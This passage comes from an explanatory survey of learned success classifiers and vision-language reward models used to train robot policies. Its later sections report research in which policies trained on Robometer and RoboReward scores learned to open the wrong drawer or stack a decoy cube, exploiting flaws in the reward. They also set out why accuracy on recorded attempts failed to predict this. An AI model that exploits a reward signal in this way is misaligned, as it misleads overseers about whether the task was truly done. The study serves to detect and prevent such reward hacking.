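REBOOT also reuses experience with other objects, which makes up half of each training batch. A discriminator trained on images of a football in the right pose would score nearly all the old experience with a T-shaped pipe as failure, and the agent would learn little from it. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the rewards from the pipe's own discriminator. The hand learned new tasks about twice as fast with this old experience. On one task, it eventually reached 80% success either way.

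### One fixed classifier per task

HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, uses only fixed classifiers, one for each task, trained before practice begins (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier labels the task complete and 0 otherwise. Luo, Xu and colleagues considered reward shaping too slow to design and too specific to each task, so people guide the robot instead. They provide 20 to 30 demonstrations at the start, and during practice they can take over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot goes wrong. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on most tasks, which included fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Their success rate was on average twice that of imitation learning with the same amount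 of human data.

*PAKT*, from NVIDIA, uses the same method for industrial assembly. Each of its four tasks has its own classifier, a small trainable network on top of a frozen ResNet-10, which is an image network pretrained on everyday photographs. The classifier receives images from cameras on the robot's wrist, and the reward is 1 if its output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The resulting policies succeeded in 98–100% of test trials, with 100 trials per policy. PAKT doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy separately, so these results are indirect evidence that the classifiers worked.

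In Singh and colleagues' 2019 robot experiments, policies trained on a fixed classifier failed in all 30 trials. Such classifiers now work, probably because of several changes.

In PAKT, the robot has few chances to reach a state that the classifier mistakes for success. It already holds the part when an episode begins, and its starting position varies by only 2 cm in each direction and about 3 degrees of rotation. An episode lasts 15 to 20 seconds. The cameras move with the wrist, so they mostly show the area around the part. The operator also recorded likely failures for the classifier's training set, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot.

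Human demonstrations and corrections show the robot how to succeed, so the classifier doesn't have to guide it there, and a reward of 0 or 1 is enough. They also keep the robot close to states like those the classifier was trained on. If the robot starts to exploit an error in the classifier, the operator can steer it away. This is a lot of work for the operator, and much of PAKT is about reducing it. PAKT lets the operator push the arm by hand and improves the way the robot tracks commands. With these changes, it needed 62–86% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL on the same tasks. All of these results came from a single trained operator.

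With log p(e=1|s) as the reward, the corridor agent could prefer false positives that score 0.7 over reaching the goal. PAKT's threshold gives a reward of 0 to both those false positives and the low-scoring cell before the goal, so the agent continues to the goal. But a false positive that scores 0.86 gets the same reward as a real success.

Even rare errors can add up when a classifier judges every frame. If it wrongly accepts one failed frame in a thousand, and the errors are independent, about 14% of 150-step failed episodes will contain a false success. *EvoHIL* reduces this risk by giving the reward only after several consecutive frames score above the threshold, unless a person confirms success. This filters out brief false positives, but it doesn't help if the robot holds still in a misleading position, because neighbouring frames then look almost the same.

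A change in lighting alone can also make a fixed classifier unreliable. In EvoHIL's tests on six tasks with two kinds of robot arm, a fixed classifier agreed poorly with people's judgments after the lighting changed, while a classifier that kept learning from their confirmations recovered. As safeguards, EvoHIL penalises updates that depart far from the original classifier and accepts a new version only if it does well on images held back from training.

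EvoHIL's classifier learns which states people confirm, which differs slightly from learning which states are successes:

P(confirmed | image) = q × P(success | image)

The factor q is the chance that the operator confirms a success. If q is constant, the ranking of states stays correct. If the operator misses more successes in one lighting condition than in another, the classifier learns to score successes too low in that condition, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

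### What happened to uncertainty-aware classifiers

None of these robot systems uses CNML. Cho and colleagues used it in 2023, but only to choose practice goals. REBOOT could in principle use any reward method based on success examples, but Hu and colleagues chose VICE.

HIL-SERL and PAKT need it less because demonstrations already lead the robot to its first success. A robot that seeks out unfamiliar states may also damage itself. These are plausible reasons for the choice, though none of the teams gives them. Robot researchers did keep a pessimistic protection, withholding the reward unless the score is high, as Vecerik and colleagues had done with two classifiers in 2018.

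### Reward models for any task

Training a separate classifier for each task requires new images and labels every time. An alternative is to train one large reward model on many tasks and describe each new task to it in words. These models build on vision-language models, which have already learned to connect images with text.

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treated success detection as answering a question about a video. People marked whether each recording showed a success and, if so, when it occurred, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and trained the Flamingo model to answer whether the task was done.

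A yes-or-no answer gives no credit for partial progress, so Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model gives a score from 1 to 5. The Robometer model, from *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), estimates both progress and the probability of success at every frame.

| Model | Training for the reward task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo success detector | recordings that people labelled as successes or failures | yes or no for a clip |
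| RoboReward | robot videos, some with altered instructions to imitate failures | progress score from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer | over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failures | progress and success probability for each frame |
| TOPReward | none | log-probability of the word "True" |

Robometer learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations by assuming that progress rises evenly, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. This assumption doesn't hold for failed attempts, where the robot may get close and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos, which lets it learn from failures without anyone giving them a progress score. They tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and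 0 for no relation. τ was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included real failures.

The better ranking seems to have helped robots learn. When Robometer supplied the reward and ended each episode on detecting success, a robot arm improved from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the arm reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Each final success rate comes from 20 test trials.

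*TOPReward* gives an existing vision-language model a prompt with the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". To detect success, the method combines scores from several prompts. On the 279 recorded attempts described earlier, its larger model had a ROC-AUC of 0.965, its smaller one 0.939 and Robometer 0.930. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure.)

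Liang and colleagues' own tests gave the opposite ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.64 for Robometer and 0.13 for TOPReward. Each team's method therefore won its own comparison, as with RCE and MURAL. The tests used different videos and measures, and the two papers describe slightly different prompts. The prompt may matter a lot, because TOPReward's developers found that wrapping the prompt in the usual chat format could greatly reduce performance.

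### When success and failure rise together

All of these scores come from recorded attempts that nobody had optimised against the reward model. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a group separate from the SERL researchers, tested what happens when a policy does train on such a reward.

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the upper drawer was already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm. Initially, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts with one kind of reward, and the researchers tested the resulting policy from 512 fixed random seeds. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

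| Reward during training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, with its success test | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With every learned reward, the robot got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer more often. With the true reward, the success rate clearly rose, while the rate of opening the wrong drawer changed by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Checking only whether the success rate was improving would not have revealed the problem with Robometer.

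The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where policies trained in simulation on Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the true reward.

Robometer's success test was particularly misleading. It counts an attempt as successful once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, the policy stayed frozen and a small program learned which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In that experiment's 4,464 attempts, the test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, after 236 steps on average, compared with 295 for real successes. Robometer's published recipe penalizes each step, so the earlier acceptance further increases the reward for opening the wrong drawer.

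### Why accuracy on recordings did not predict this

Robometer looked accurate on the original policy's attempts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.850. Of the 424 failures among them, however, 352 were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Robometer ranked successes above them 91.4% of the time. For the 72 wrong-object failures the figure was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

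(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

Training depends on a different comparison. Suppose the policy maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then changes the probability of each attempt according to its reward r:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

If the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's reward averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both should become more common. The remaining failures, which therefore averaged about 0.18, should become less common. For example, if every attempt received the average reward for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. With a reward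 of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and β chosen to give the same 30% success rate, wrong-object failures would fall to 12%.

This can happen even when Robometer scores the right drawer higher than the wrong one, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above an attempt that does nothing. If wrong-object failures also get the highest scores, a weaker penalty or longer training can make them replace successes. This happened in two runs of the experiment with the frozen policy, where the success rate fell.

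Before training, the robot already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, and training only had to make this more frequent. The usual warning about fixed classifiers is that the policy will find false positives in unfamiliar states, but this false positive was already part of the robot's behaviour. Keeping the robot close to its original behaviour therefore slows the problem but doesn't prevent it.

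Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy of almost the same colour nearby. The original policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. They predicted problems only if the decoy was in the favoured position. Training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and reduced them from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

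This suggests a test before training, in which a person labels a few hundred attempts by the original policy and compares the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts those failures could replace. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction in advance. It has to be repeated for each new policy and reward, and it covers only the kinds of failure that people have thought to label.

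The underlying fault is that Robometer doesn't reliably connect the instruction to the right object. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. Its training data includes videos with the wrong instruction, but these come from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the same action on another object in the scene. PAKT's operator did much the same by recording a memory module at the wrong slot, which is easier when there is only one task. In tests by its developers, TOPReward matched videos to instructions better than Robometer did, but *CRITICHACK* didn't include it, and it could have the same fault despite a high ROC-AUC.

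In simulation, one fix needs no labels. After each attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show the drawer in its starting position. With this change, training raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. The fix is harder to apply on a physical robot, because it would require moving objects within recorded video.

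A simple success classifier also worked as a reward. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, then used it to train a different starting policy. Successes rose by 15.9 points and wrong-object failures fell by about 1 point. Training the same starting policy with Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Three quarters of the labelled attempts came from policies from earlier development rounds, including some trained on a learned reward. The classifier's negatives therefore included failures that optimisation had already produced, as they do in VICE.
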